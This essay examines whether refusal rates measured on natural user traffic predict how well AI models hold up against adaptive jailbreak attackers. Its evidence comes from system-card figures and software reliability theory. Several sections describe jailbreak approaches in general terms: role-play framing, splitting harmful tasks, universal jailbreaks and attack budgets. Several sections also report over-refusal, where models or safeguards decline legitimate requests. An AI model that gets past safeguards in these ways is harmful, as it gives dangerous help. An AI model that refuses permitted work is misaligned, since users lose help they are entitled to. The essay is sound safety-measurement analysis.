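# What refusal rates on natural user traffic reveal about worst-case safety

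## What refusal rates and worst-case safety measure

A refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that an AI model declines. Companies that build chat models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish refusal rates and similar scores for requests about weapons, hacking, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. They often compute these scores on natural traffic, meaning conversations that users started for their own purposes, rather than on prompts written for a test. Worst-case safety is how well a system holds up against the strongest attacker within a stated budget and level of access. A developer can compute a refusal rate from logs it already holds, but measuring worst-case safety requires searching for attacks that may not appear in any log. Worst-case safety would therefore be easier to assess if a good refusal rate on natural traffic implied it.

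OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a new model, gives a typical published figure. OpenAI scored an earlier model's responses to cybersecurity requests from production chats on a scale from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed), and that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.983. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past safety training, and it refused only 59.0% of the cyber attacks. The 0.983 average therefore does not mean that someone who wants help with a break-in will fail about 98 times in 100. The gap is much wider in biology, where the model scored 0.943 on severe requests but refused only 10.3% of severe attack prompts.

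The comparison needs some care. The 0.983 is an average safety score, not a count of refusals, and the biology score mixes production data with synthetic and red-team prompts. The attackers wrote their prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on them. It would be wrong, then, to treat 59% as the "true" figure behind the 98.3%. Still, a reader who had only the production-chat scores would have ranked the models wrongly for this purpose. GPT-6 Astra scores slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on production chats, at 0.970, and refuses 91.5% of the cyber attack prompts. (Part of that lead may come from the way OpenAI built the set, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that had no role in Astra's training.)

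### How a model comes to refuse

After only its initial training on text, a language model will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers change this through safety training, in which they give the model example requests and reinforce responses that fit a written policy. For biology, OpenAI uses synthetic, production and semi-synthetic examples, and adds adversarial training, which exposes the model to attempts to trick it. The model learns a tendency to follow the policy rather than a fixed rule. Because it samples its words at random, it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single trial misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

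Many developers now report a safe completion rate, the share of responses that a grader (a model or a person) finds within policy, whether or not the model refused. This differs from a refusal rate because a model can respond helpfully and harmlessly to a worrying message, and it can also open with a refusal and then provide what it just declined to give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the latter pattern. In one test, the model declined to name a dose of a drug that the user wanted to inject, then gave specifics on how to inject it more safely.

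System-level safeguards work even when the model itself would have complied. In OpenAI's products, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and if so, a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the response. For some uses, another classifier monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI also reviews accounts whose behaviour looks dangerous and may restrict or ban them.

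A refusal rate applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and monitoring. When Anthropic sent harmful test prompts to Fable 5.1 through its API, with no standing instructions, 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The weights were identical, but the failure rate was about eleven times higher through the API. Neither figure includes the effect of the real-time monitoring that Anthropic applies in production.

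### Jailbreaks, attackers and budgets

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it is trained to withhold. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction or role play, and others split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Many work only for a single request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

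Jailbreak tests can be static or adaptive. In a static test, testers run a fixed list of attack prompts against the model and count the successes, as OpenAI did for the 59.0% figure. In an adaptive test, a human or automated attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attackers can support a claim of robustness. As evidence, they broke twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

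How far an adaptive attacker gets depends on access and on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, time, money and skill the attacker may use. Access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to seeing only its text output. Anthropic gives its automated attacker 400 calls to the model, tells it when a safeguard has blocked something, and lets it rewind the conversation to try another route. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. Anyone citing this result should say that it reflects 74 hours of one firm's effort.

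There is some disagreement about whether the definition should include a budget. Nasr and colleagues want no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That seems right for judging a proposed defence but is hard to apply to a deployed product. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning. If so, an attacker with no limits can break every product on the market, and the worst case no longer distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. Stating a budget makes it possible to compare them again.

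### An average and a maximum

Let $x$ stand for an input, which may be a whole conversation, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the system gives harmful help when someone sends $x$ once. Let $D(x)$ be the share of harmful requests in natural traffic that take the form $x$. The failure rate on those requests is then an average:

$$R = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x)$$

If every response is either a refusal or harmful help, the refusal rate is $1 - R$. Worst-case safety concerns a maximum instead. Write $A(b)$ for the set of inputs that the strongest attacker can find and send within a budget $b$:

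$$W(b) = \max_{x \in A(b)} f(x)$$

Most of the difficulty in inferring $W$ from $R$ arises because only the formula for $R$ includes the weights $D(x)$.

Suppose a million conversations contain 500 harmful requests, and the model refuses 495 of them. The refusal rate on harmful requests is 99%, with five failures per million conversations. Suppose also that a certain rewording, which nobody in the sample used, gets harmful help every time. Its weight in the traffic is zero, so it adds nothing to $R$, and the refusal rate stays at 99%. But an attacker with enough budget to find the rewording faces a model with $W = 1$, or total failure.

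The refusal rate also wouldn't change much when the rewording first got out. If one person used it ten times in the next million conversations, on top of the usual 500 harmful requests, the model would refuse 495 of 510, or 97%. If it spread and people used it 500 times, the model would refuse 495 of 1,000, just under half. The rate would fall even though the model hadn't changed, because a refusal rate on natural traffic depends partly on what users ask.

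The average does limit how often some inputs can fail. If one wording makes up a share $w$ of the harmful requests, its failure probability can be at most $R/w$, since a higher one would by itself push the average above $R$. With $R$ at 1%, a wording that accounts for a fifth of harmful requests can fail at most 5% of the time, but one that accounts for 1% or less could fail every time. So a low failure rate is decent evidence about common requests, but it doesn't limit the failure probability of rare ones. A high failure rate does imply poor worst-case safety, because attackers can send anything that ordinary users send, so $W$ is at least as large as $R$.

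Something similar happens with actual models. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define a close relative of $W$, the largest probability of a harmful answer over all the prompts that an attacker has found within $q$ queries. They tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When the models always chose their most probable next word, none of them gave a harmful answer to a direct request. The researchers then added up the probability of harmful answers that each model might have given instead, within a limited tree of likely continuations. It came to 0.004 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. Next they let the attacker choose among 18 known jailbreak templates. The maximum rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models and to 0.782 for Mistral's. Of these three, the two that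 looked safest on direct requests ended up the most exposed. (The tree leaves out unlikely continuations, so the full probabilities may be higher.)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes its offline test conversations as closer to a "worst case" than live traffic, because OpenAI built them around situations that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 on the mental-health conversations in that collection. The term "worst case" can be confusing here because the score is still an average, only over a harder distribution. Measuring a maximum would require someone to search for the conversation on which the model does worst.

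### Why both quantities matter

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. This figure is a prevalence, the number of violating responses per turn of actual use, so it depends on how often users raise the subject as well as on how the model responds. Over a hundred million turns, it would mean about 8,600 violations, and halving the rate would prevent about 4,300 of them. The average reflects what ordinary users encounter, so it is the right measure for harms like this, which are spread thinly over many people. A worst-case figure would add little, since a determined user can presumably get an insult out of any model.

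Five failures per million conversations may be acceptable if the failures are nasty jokes, but even one could be too many if it gives someone help with a biological weapon, because the damage from such failures is not proportional to their number.

OpenAI argues, however, that one bad response does not amount to a catastrophe, because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps with safeguards placed along it. If an attack takes ten steps and the model fails independently on 1% of requests at each step, an attacker with one try per step completes the attack with probability 1 in $10^{20}$. An attacker who can retry each step until it works needs about a thousand requests on average, which gives account monitoring plenty of evidence to work with. With a universal jailbreak that never fails, the attack takes ten requests. The chain argument is therefore strong against attackers who must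 find a new trick at every step, but against someone with a universal jailbreak it depends almost entirely on the safeguards outside the model.

### What prediction would require

The refusal rate on natural traffic could predict worst-case safety if the traffic contained enough of the attacks. Every input within the attacker's reach would need enough weight in $D$ for the limit $R/w$ to be informative. Software engineers call a distribution like $D$ the operational profile of a system, and attackers need not draw their inputs from it.

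Otherwise, $f$ would have to be nearly constant across different phrasings of the same request. The model would have to respond to a person's intent rather than to familiar wording, so that results on the sampled phrasings carried over to others. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on harmful requests disguised by changes in style, concludes that refusal still depends too much on how a request is worded.

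Even a flat $f$ describes only what happens on one attempt. Calculating what happens over a thousand attempts from it would require assuming that attackers learn little from the model's responses, but adaptive attackers by definition learn from them.

Finally, the developer would have to measure the same system that the attacker faces, including the model version, standing instructions and safeguards. This is probably the easiest condition to arrange, but published figures often don't meet it. OpenAI's 0.983 and 59.0% both describe GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers and account bans used in ChatGPT.

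## How refusal benchmarks are built from user conversations

To turn user conversations into a refusal figure, a developer has to decide whose conversations to use, which to keep, how to grade the model's answers and what to divide the failures by. Some of these choices change the result by a factor of several hundred.

### Whose conversations

For the harassment forecast in its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI sampled uniformly from text-only ChatGPT conversations with users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The forecast therefore doesn't cover users who opted out, and a person planning a crime has an obvious reason to do so. It is hard to say how much this matters, because OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't allow it to analyse conversations from users who opted out.

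OpenAI also strips out identifying details, which changes the text that the grader reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts and suggests that de-identification may have caused some false alarms. (Presumably an answer that mentions a detail missing from the cleaned-up prompt looks invented.)

To test a new model on a logged conversation, the developer removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one in its place. The rest of the conversation stays the same, including the old model's earlier replies. If the new model had written those too, the conversation might never have reached that point, or might have reached it sooner.

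Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's logs, so researchers who want natural conversations often use public collections. Probably the best known is WildChat, released in 2024 by Wenting Zhao and colleagues, who offered free access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and recorded the conversations of users who consented. It contains about a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, in dozens of languages. Automatic classifiers flagged roughly a tenth of the user messages as toxic. Zhao and colleagues suspected that a chatbot without registration attracts people who wouldn't type the same things into an account with their name on it. Researchers can replay WildChat conversations through newer models to forecast the models' behaviour, but the conversations come from one free service in 2023 and 2024, so a refusal rate computed on them could be quite different from the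 rate on ChatGPT today.

### Random samples and hard cases

A random sample of chats contains very few harmful requests, so developers often test on a set of harmful requests instead. OpenAI's older set was the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025, recent models were getting nearly everything on it right. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the differences between models are mostly noise. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of an earlier model, o4-mini, on the standard set, but tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on a newer, harder set.

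OpenAI introduced the newer set, Production Benchmarks, with ChatGPT agent in 2025, and later announced in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing the old set. The new conversations have many turns, cover several languages and focus on situations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the challenging requests as coming from production and from adversarial human red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI usually describes the set as "representative of challenging examples from production data", which could include conversations modelled on real ones. The name therefore doesn't guarantee that every prompt is natural traffic.

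The early scores varied a lot by subject. GPT-5 Thinking scored 1.000 on extremism, 0.954 on violent wrongdoing, 0.865 on non-violent wrongdoing, 0.815 on harassment and only 0.466 on mental health, according to figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports both this kind of score and an estimate for ordinary traffic. As a pilot, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write the last reply, and estimated how many of the model's outputs would break each policy. The table compares the two results, with the traffic estimates converted to violations per 100,000 outputs.

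| Category | Score on hard cases | Estimated violations per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 0.790 | 46.6 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 47.1 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 20.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 5.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.971 | 22.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 2.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 10.1 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.9 |

On harassment, the model failed on 21% of the hard cases, about 450 times its estimated failure rate of 0.047% of outputs in traffic. OpenAI warns alongside its hard-case scores that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

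There is no simple way to convert a violation rate on hard cases into a rate for normal traffic. OpenAI tests for gender stereotypes with prompts chosen to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, then divides the result by ten. The equivalent divisor in the table would be about 130 for violent wrongdoing and about 1,270 for violence. No divisor works in two categories, because the model got a perfect score on the hard cases but still had some estimated violations in traffic. Some of those may be grading errors, and the categories may not match exactly. Even so, the violation rate on a hard set is not a reliable upper limit on the rate elsewhere.

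The two measures can also disagree about which model is better. From GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the harassment score on hard cases worsened from 0.810 to 0.790, while estimated violations in traffic improved from 55.9 to 46.6 per 100,000. Both changes are small, and OpenAI considers the two models generally on par on the hard set. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for that model's August update, reports a larger disagreement. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI also designed to be difficult, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on live users. It was still investigating the disparity when it published the card.

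The sets also seem to be small. In July and August 2026, every extremism score that OpenAI published was 0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962, 0.981 or 1.000. A set of 53 conversations would produce these scores with zero to five failures. If the set is that size, each failure lowers the score by almost 0.02, and the apparent decline from GPT-5.4's 1.000 to GPT-5.5's 0.925 is a difference of four conversations.

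### How the grader labels an answer

Language models do most of the grading by checking each answer against the relevant OpenAI policy. OpenAI called the resulting score not_unsafe until at least August 2026. In the September GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls the primary metric the safe completion rate and applies it to the model's actions as well as its response. This matters for agents because a model can write a harmless response while using a tool to do something harmful. The two definitions are otherwise similar, and neither metric is strictly a refusal rate.

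Graders make mistakes, and a few mistakes can change a score substantially. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and explained in a footnote that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, so the grader was wrong to count them as failures. A reader who missed the footnote could wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to produce hateful content.

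A pass-or-fail score also counts mild and severe violations equally, even when the grader applies the rule correctly. GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexual exploitation, but OpenAI researchers who read the outputs judged them to be low in severity.

On ordinary traffic, false alarms are a bigger problem because real violations are rare. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 answers break a policy, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a thousand. It will flag about 150 answers, about 100 of them wrongly, so the estimated prevalence will be three times the true one even though the grader is right 99.9% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

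A change in the measuring process can affect the estimated violation rate as much as a change of model. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that drop probably came from the measuring process, which OpenAI had changed substantially since April. When it ran both models through the July process, it found no significant difference between them on harassment, and it warned that the old and new estimates weren't comparable.

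The hard-case scores have the same problem. In March 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking a score of 0.923 on non-violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.4 Thinking 1.000, and called the improvement statistically significant. In the April card, GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 0.993 in the same category, which nearly erases the improvement. The older GPT-5.1 Thinking went from 0.837 to 0.990 between the two cards, cutting its failure rate from 16.3% to 1.0%. OpenAI reports scores for the latest version of each older model, so the models may have changed slightly. But updates seem unlikely to fully explain why three models that looked clearly different in March looked nearly identical in April.

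The categories change as well. In July, OpenAI merged harassment, GPT-5.4's weakest category, into hate, so harassment no longer has its own row. It also renamed violence "gore" because the violence test had covered only graphic content, not help with violent acts. OpenAI now advises readers not to compare scores from different cards. This is good advice, but it means nobody can use the cards to follow a category over several years. The October 2026 *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for GPT-6.1 Terra still has a section on challenging prompts.

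### What to divide by

The choice of denominator changes the safe rate even when the model and its failures stay the same. Suppose the model replied four times in each of the million conversations in the earlier example, which contained 500 harmful requests, five of which got harmful help. The safe rate is then 99.9999% across all four million replies but 99% across the 500 harmful requests.

Suppose the developer uses these logs to build a set of hard cases. It keeps the five conversations with bad answers and adds 15 in which the model came close to giving harmful help. On the logged answers, the model passes 15 of 20, or 75%. All three percentages are correct and are based on the same five bad answers. The first is useful for estimating how often users get a bad answer, the second for judging how the model treats harmful requests, and the third mainly for checking whether the next model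 has fixed known problems.

The 75% score would probably rise on a second run even if the model hadn't changed. The model samples its answers at random, so some of the five failures were partly due to chance. If the model gives harmful help one time in five in each of those conversations, and one time in 20 in each of the other 15, the expected number of failures on a rerun is 1.75, for a score of about 91%. A developer that compared the new run with the original logs could report a 16-point improvement even though the model was the same. Comparing new results with a fresh run of the old model removes this effect, but the set would still be harder for the old model than for an equally safe one with different weaknesses, because the developer chose the set by looking at the old model's failures.

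A failure rate also depends on whether it counts messages or conversations. In most of its hard-case tests, OpenAI grades only the last reply. In its simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, it grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policy. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.977 on self-harm, so 2.3% of its replies broke the policy. If each conversation had 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could range from 2.3%, if the bad replies were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to 46%, if each was in a different conversation. The conversation is arguably the more natural unit for a user in distress.

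### Over-refusal

A model that declined every request would score 100% on all of these tests but would be useless. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose or a novelist's question about poisons. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal rate just by making it more likely to decline any request.

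In its system cards, Anthropic reports how often a model responds harmlessly to violative requests, which are single messages that break Anthropic's usage policy, and how often it refuses benign requests on sensitive subjects. The 2026 cards also include higher-difficulty versions of these tests, and the results for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai and through the API come from the higher-difficulty harmful prompts. Anthropic organises the tests around the subjects in its usage policy and doesn't aim to sample what people send to Claude, so the scores shouldn't be called refusal rates on natural traffic unless Anthropic states that the prompts came from users.

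OpenAI's biology tests show how a reduction in harmful answers can come with more unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that the safety score on severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for GPT-6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. The share of benign requests refused unnecessarily rose from 1.1% to 3.6%. To illustrate the scale, suppose these rates held in traffic with a thousand severe requests and a million benign ones. GPT-6 Sol would prevent 55 more harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse 25,000 more benign requests. That many extra refusals may well be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but would be far too many to prevent rude jokes.

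The trade-off between safety and helpfulness isn't fixed, because a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can improve on both. GPT-6 Astra matches GPT-6 Sol's 0.998 on severe biology requests while refusing fewer benign ones (2.2%). OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 in its general safety tests, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. The biology results don't quite fit that description, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1% of the benign requests.

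Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful answer its policy allows, rather than to choose between full compliance and refusal. For example, a model might explain in general terms how a class of toxins works but leave out anything a person could act on. OpenAI reports that this training made GPT-5 Thinking safer and more helpful than the refusal-trained o3, especially on requests that could serve either good or bad ends.

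Safeguards outside the model can also over-refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. They also interfered with harmless work, so OpenAI let users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. The hard-case scores don't capture this interference because OpenAI runs those tests on the model alone.

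Over-refusal can inflate scores on jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, resisted attacks better than earlier models did, but OpenAI cautions that Luna may owe part of this improvement to refusing more often in general, even when a request is legitimate.

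## Statistical testing on expected use, and how much it can prove

Measuring a refusal rate on a random sample of user conversations is a new use of an old software testing method. Since the 1970s, software engineers have estimated how often a program will fail by running it on inputs drawn from its expected use. They have also worked out how many trials are needed to support a claim about a given failure rate, and the number is very large when failures are rare.

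### Testing on an operational profile

John Musa, who managed software at Bell Labs in the 1970s, did much to make this idea routine practice. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for the software-testing website StickyMinds, he explains it using Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T product that forwards calls to numbers the subscriber has programmed in.

The testers begin by listing the system's operations, or main tasks, such as processing a fax call. They then assign each operation its probability of occurring in actual use, and these probabilities form the operational profile. Musa found them easier to get than engineers expected, because a company's business side has often already estimated them to justify building the product. The testers divide their test cases among the operations in proportion to these probabilities. Processing a fax call got 17% of Fone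 Follower's 500 test cases, or 85. Within an operation, they choose with equal probability among the kinds of input that the program handles differently. In load tests, they pick operations at random according to the profile.

If test inputs are drawn at random from the profile, the share that fails estimates the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance $p$ that one input drawn from the profile causes a failure. If the profile consists of the harmful requests in natural traffic, and harmful help counts as failure, then $p$ is the average failure rate $R$ defined earlier.

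Musa also lets testers run critical operations more often than users would. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, but the raw share of failures then no longer estimates $p$, and testers have to reweight the results to match real use. Choosing tests with equal probability within an operation is another approximation. It probably does little harm with phone numbers, but it would be riskier with a chat model because refusals depend so much on wording.

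### Finding faults and estimating reliability

The software researchers Phyllis Frankl, Dick Hamlet, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini distinguish debug testing from operational testing. A debug tester looks for faults so that programmers can remove them, and can choose the inputs that seem most likely to make the program fail. An operational tester wants to know how reliable the program is in use, and must use the inputs that the profile supplies. Debug testing can improve a program a lot without measuring how reliable it has become. OpenAI's sets of challenging conversations are closer to debug tests, so it isn't surprising that their failure rates don't convert into rates for ordinary traffic.

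Old fault data from IBM shows how much the aim of finding faults can differ from the aim of reducing failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces a table that sorts the faults in nine IBM products by how often each would cause a failure. In the first product, 34.2% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Another 0.7% would each cause one about every 19 months. These rates imply that the 0.7% caused roughly 42% of all failures, while the 34.2% caused less than 1%. A debug tester who found and fixed every fault in the rarest class would have removed a third of the faults but left the failure rate almost unchanged.

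### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. Each trial passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants to rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean run unlikely, say 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the number of clean trials needed is

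$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A thousand clean trials therefore support a failure rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood asks for about 4,600 clean trials to support a failure probability of one in a thousand, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.3% or higher, a tester would see no failures in a thousand trials at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

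A test with a few failures still gives an upper limit, but a weaker one. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. In the earlier example of five failures in 500 harmful requests, the measured failure rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.1%.

The choice of denominator matters here too. A million conversations without any harmful help would support a failure rate below three in a million conversations. But if only 500 of them contained a harmful request, they would support only a failure rate below 0.6% on harmful requests. If harmful requests stayed that rare, it would take about six billion conversations without a failure to support a rate below one in a million on those requests. Small benchmarks support much weaker claims. If OpenAI's extremism set has 53 conversations, as its scores suggest, a perfect score is compatible with failing on up to 5.5%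 of similar conversations.

### What the bound assumes

The bound requires independent trials. If 1,000 conversations came from 50 people who each kept asking for the same thing, the effective number of trials could be nearer 50, and the limit would rise from 0.3% to about 6%. Running one prompt through a chat model 1,000 times gives 1,000 independent trials of that prompt only. If all of them were clean, the 0.3% limit would apply to $f(x)$ for that prompt $x$, but $f$ could still have any value for the next prompt.

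The trials must also match the mix of inputs the system will receive in use, so the bound covers hostile users only if their inputs are as frequent in the test as in use. Littlewood warned in 2000 that the reliability models could not predict how a program would perform in one environment from tests in another.

The system also has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The conservative response is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the clean trials since the last fix. For a chat model, this would mean restarting the count whenever the developer changed the weights, the standing instructions or the classifiers. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, so under this rule three million clean trials on the July version would not have counted towards its replacement.

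Finally, the bound assumes a perfect grader. If a grader catches only half of the failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of trials can bound how often that kind occurs. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand acceptable answers, someone has to check about 3,000 false alarms before calling a test of three million trials clean.

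### Why life-critical rates are out of reach

Some aircraft equipment has to meet a target of less than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets such a target. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

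Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six versions. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood describes similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

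Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a Bayesian version of the argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. The simplest case is a tester who begins with no view at all and treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ trials will also be clean is

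$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this probability is almost exactly one half. Littlewood gives the same result in hours of operation, where a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. A developer who started with no view of the failure rate and wanted to be 90% sure that the next million conversations would be free of failures would first need about nine million failure-free conversations.

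Chat models are easier to test than flight controls in that testing can take less time. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour mission contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli concede that testing takes less time for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. In their example, with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A developer can run many conversations with a chat model in parallel, so three million trials are feasible, unlike $10^{10}$ hours of flight.

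### Modest claims and other evidence

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that putting numbers on software reliability is worthwhile, at least for programs small enough to test millions of times. Some engineers had taken the NASA result to mean that it was pointless. Ashmore could run 320 test cases a second on one processor core, fast enough to finish in about four hours the 4.61 million clean tests needed to support a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence. Ashmore could also test some small programs on every possible input. This isn't feasible for a chat model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about $10^{47}$ possible messages of just ten tokens.

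A modest reliability figure can be useful because it affects what engineers fix. Ashmore gives the example of a system that fails if one mechanical part fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. If engineers assume an absurdly low rate for the software, such as $10^{-31}$, they will concentrate on the single part. But if they can justify only $10^{-2}$ for the software, and the backup's rate is $10^{-2}$ too, the pair contributes about $10^{-4}$ and becomes the larger risk.

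Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people often cite their earlier paper for a hard limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, which they never set. They think the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. They also observe that as testing gets cheaper, the main doubt becomes whether the test set-up and the oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) can be trusted. This seems true of language models now. A large developer can probably afford three million test conversations, but getting three million sufficiently accurate labels is much harder.

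A tester who has other evidence can use it as a Bayesian prior. If that evidence is worth 2,000 earlier clean trials, then 1,000 new ones support a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.3%. But the 2,000 is hard to justify. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, engineers had evidence about the reactor protection software from its production process, automated code analysis and extensive testing, though the tests weren't representative of real demands. Experts judged that all this supported a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per demand, but not the $10^{-4}$ originally required. (The weaker figure turned out to be enough once engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant.) Littlewood thinks such judgements are hard to make well, because nobody knows how much a successful code analysis should add to a successful test.

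Littlewood also describes a case where evidence about two systems supports a stronger claim than testing could. Sizewell B has a complex software system backed by a much simpler hard-wired one. If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The calculation assumes the simple system's imperfection is independent of the complex system's failures, which Littlewood finds plausible.

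The same argument doesn't apply to a chat model and the classifier that checks it. The argument relies on a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it perfect, and nobody can do that for a classifier trained on examples. Multiplying the two failure rates instead would assume that the model and the classifier fail independently. Experiments found that separately written programs don't fail independently, partly because some inputs are harder for every program.

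### A method for language models

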